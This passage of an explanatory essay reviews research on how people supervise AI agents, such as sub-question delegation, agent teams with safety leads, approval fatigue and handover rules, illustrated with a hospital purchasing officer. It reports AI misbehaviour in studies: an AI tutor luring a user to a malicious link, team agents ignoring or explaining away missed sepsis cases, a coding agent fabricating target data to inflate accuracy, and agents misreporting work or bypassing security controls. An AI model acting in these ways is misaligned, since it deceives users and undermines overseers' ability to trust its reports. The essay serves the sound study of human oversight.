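The experiment is also a poor test of independent judgment. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to people answering the sub-questions without viewing the model's answers, but they describe an interface that displays those answers. GPT-5-mini wrote every final answer, so a wrong one doesn't show that a person judged badly. On the reading questions, the model passed only 0.5% of the sub-questions to people.

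The 17 questions about deception also lower the overall figure for sub-questions, because every final answer to them was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get its user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the problem into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Without the deception questions, accuracy with sub-questions was about 31%, modestly better than the 25% for people alone but below the 33% for people who saw two candidates.

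Sub-questions worked best when people had to look up several separate facts. In those cases, people answered almost half of the sub-questions, and 49% of the final answers were right, compared with 32% for people alone and 30% for the model alone. This result comes from only 20 questions, but it makes sense because a person could find each fact without understanding the whole problem.

The purchasing officer could use this arrangement for prices and delivery dates. But if an agent split "Which bid should we take?" into ten questions about prices, the hospital's need for a reliable supplier might be left out. A person should therefore write the list of sub-questions, or at least read it before the work starts.

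It is also hard to know which questions to give to people. On a wider set of 952 questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Letting people decide some of the questions on which its confidence was low raised this only to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect way of choosing could have added almost nine percentage points. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception transcripts it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

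### Teams of agents with and without a safety lead

Having agents check one another may not be enough for a hospital to avoid this problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can be less careful than one agent working alone, even when they all run on the same model.

The agents' main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs.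 The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. They ran the finished program on real patient data less often, so they noticed less often that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the gap on this task. That share is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers randomly assigned agents to teams but only observed their behavior.

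The researchers then tried several remedies on this task and on a second one, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. One was a "safety lead", a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another was a "safety document", which the manager agent wrote before dividing the work and which stated what the program had to achieve.

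| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain in share of recommended articles that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 4 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 2 points (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The lead alone helped a great deal on the sepsis task but not clearly on the news task. Group chat was erratic, raising the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowering it by 3 points with another model. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program didn't reliably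 close it either.

A team can raise these scores by being more cautious as well as by being more skilled. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. A safety lead may therefore have made the teams more cautious without making them better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital might well want that caution when a missed case is fatal, but it would want less for low-stakes decisions such as choosing office chairs.

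These teams included no people, so we can only infer that naming one person would help a team of people and agents. The inference is plausible because people also leave problems to others. For example, managers who were used to seeing AI agents on organization charts took less responsibility for documents when they thought an "AI employee" had drafted them. But a human lead can't run every test or reread every file in seconds. The safety lead also had the authority to fix anything it found. An officer would need the original bids, enough time and the right to send a comparison back.

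Without these, her signature may only determine who gets blamed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn against this "moral crumple zone", where an organization puts people into a chain of agents to absorb liability without giving them meaningful control. For long chains, they propose points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. A short-lived agent can't pay damages after it shuts down, so the first option makes sense only if a company or a deposit covers them.

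### What supervisors check

Even a supervisor with time and authority may check the wrong parts of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with a coding agent for 30 minutes. Their task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

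The data didn't include who had left, as the written task stated. When the researchers tried the task beforehand with a single prompt, the agent made up the missing information from other columns and then "predicted" it from those same columns, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 had this flaw, and none of them noticed it. Four of the 11 counted as experts, based on their own ratings of their experience and skills.

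Nine of the 20 participants reviewed the agent's work only superficially. Two participants, one of them among these nine, read much of the agent's output but still produced work that scored low on validity. The one outside the nine said that she couldn't really pick out issues but would keep reading. Two more of the nine had agents check the work, and both ended up with complete reports that contained the flaw. This fits the weak results of mutual review in the teams of agents.

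In a later exercise without AI, participants looked for errors in a finished analysis. Most errors visible in the text were caught by more than half of them. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who didn't use the software being studied. But nobody noticed that the written interpretation ignored near-zero correlations in the results. Similarly, an officer may question a sentence about excluding a supplier but never check a price in the agent's table against the bid.

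Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Those who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of their reports, compared with 76% for the others, though they might have caught up with more time. The study was small and didn't assign people to ways of working, so it can suggest what good supervision looks like but can't show that such supervision causes better results.

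Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Users expected the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious and the hardest to notice. These ratings reflect users' expectations and don't measure what they would actually catch. Users who had never experienced a kind of failure tended to rate it as more serious and harder to notice, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation.

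Users most often responded to failures by changing the agent's instructions. They started checking work manually mainly after an agent had misreported something or had met a target without doing what they wanted. One user now looks at the changed lines of code instead of trusting the agent's summary. An officer who opens the bids only after a summary has misled her will start checking too late, especially if each agent works for her only once.

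When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure without prompting, only half described a specific one. Together they came up with 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading examples, though, at least some participants recognized each kind from experience. A short list of possible failures might therefore help supervisors remember what to look for, though the study didn't test this.

### When approval becomes routine

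Some systems try to keep people in control by asking for permission before each action. Tomašev and colleagues argue that if these requests come too often, people may slip into "heuristic approval", accepting them without a proper check. They base this argument on an analogy with alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to constant and often false alarms, and didn't run an experiment to test it.

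*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These reports can't show how often the same habits cause no trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A 99% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a hospital's officers trust the agents, or that the agents deserve that trust.

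People can approve a plan instead of every step, or software can screen the actions and interrupt people only for risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed such designs and found that only screening by risk was claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, but that no product in use had adopted it by May. By August, coding agents in use combined reusable permission rules with automated review, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues likewise want routine actions to go through without interruption, and uncertain or unexpected ones to require a person to step in or give a reason.

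Screening can help even if it misses some harmful actions. Suppose an officer gets 60 requests a day, three of them harmful, and is so rushed that she stops only 30% of the harmful ones. Software then cuts the requests to six, which include 90% of the harmful ones on average. If she now has time to stop 80% of the harmful requests she sees, she will stop 72% of all harmful requests. She would match her earlier result even if the software passed on only about 38% of the harmful ones. But if she could stop 80% even with 60 requests a day, screening would lower the share she stops to 72%. The case for screening therefore depends on how much people's attention falls as the number of requests grows.

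The wording of a request also affects how carefully the officer checks the work. It is easy to say yes to "Approve this comparison?" without looking any further. A specific question, such as "The second supplier's line items add up to $1,200 less than its stated total. Which figure should I use?", prompts the officer to look at the bid.

### Agreeing beforehand when a person takes over

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree before a mission when a person will take back control from a robot. This agreement, which they call a "concept of operations", sets out what the robot may do alone, what triggers a change of control, how the robot signals uncertainty and who is responsible for its actions. For example, a slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close human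 control.

Webb and Hunt acknowledge that people who have just met a robot have little time to write such rules, and suggest that each field could adopt a standard approach. This should be easier with short-lived software agents, because a hospital can write the rules once and apply them to every new instance. An agent might compare ordinary bids by itself. Whenever a total doesn't add up or a supplier changes the standard contract terms, it would hand over to the officer, who would then work from the bids rather than the agent's table.

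Such a rule works only if something detects the trigger. A mismatch in a total is a better trigger than the agent's own doubt, since GPT-5-mini's confidence gave no useful signal on the deception transcripts. The officer must also remain able to do the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who step in only for difficult cases can lose the skills those cases require, and suggest occasionally giving people tasks an agent could do.

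Webb and Hunt aim for trust that is "good enough" for the task rather than as high as possible. They call this satisficing. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, a teammate can lower it with a timely warning about the robot's limits.

This aim differs from calibrated reliance, but the two often lead to the same decision. Suppose a wrong comparison loses four times as much as a right one gains. Using an agent is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time.

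| Agent's real accuracy | Officer's estimate | Is her trust good enough to use it? | Should she use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | No | Yes |
| 70% | 85% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 60% | No | No |

In the first and last rows, her estimate is off by ten points or more, but she still makes the right decision. She only needs an estimate on the correct side of the threshold, which makes "good enough" trust useful when there is little time to learn about an agent.

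The danger in the third row is that a robot can regain its teammates' trust by apologizing after a failure, so that the team trusts it enough to continue even though it is as unreliable as before. Webb and Hunt's warnings about limits would help only if somebody knew how reliable the robot was. Webb and Hunt also suggest that heavy use of a robot with few interventions may indicate strong trust, although fatigue could produce the same pattern. A system that adjusts to people's trust therefore also needs a measured success rate. Even then, the threshold only determines whether to use the agent at all, and calibrated reliance also requires her to reject its individual mistakes.

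### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person does | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent offers two answers | Picks one or gives another | Wrong candidates can mislead | Xu and colleagues: clear gain where the model was right, none established where it was wrong |
| Agent passes on sub-questions | Looks up particular facts | The real question can get lost | Same experiment: promising for finding facts, failed on deception |
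| Person guides each stage | Sets the steps and questions assumptions | Much less finished in the same time | Ma and colleagues: 20 people, no random assignment |
| Person approves every action | Answers frequent requests | Attention | Incident reports and arguments suggest that it wears people out |
| Person approves only risky actions | Makes fewer, harder decisions | Harmful actions that the screening misses | Mostly argument |
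| One lead and a written standard | Tests the whole result and can change it | Time, and perhaps excessive caution | Srinivasan and colleagues: experiments with teams of agents only |
| Handover rules agreed beforehand | Takes over under set conditions | Writing the rules and staying in practice | A proposal that nobody has tested as a whole |

The hospital could combine several of these by naming the officer as the lead, giving her a one-page standard for a sound comparison, and having the agent interrupt her only when a total doesn't match. She would still have to check some figures herself, because a misread delivery date doesn't affect any total. To avoid being led by the agent's answer, she could read those figures in the bids before looking at its table.

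How many figures she should check depends on where the errors are. In the earlier example of a comparison with 40 figures, the 8 from scans contained 2.4 errors on average and the other 32 only 0.64. Suppose each check takes two minutes, her time costs $60 an hour, and she catches every error in the figures she checks. Checking the scanned figures would cost $16, or about $7 per error, and checking the rest $64, or $100 per error. Both may be worth it for a large contract, but if she has only 20 minutes left before noon, she should check the scanned figures.
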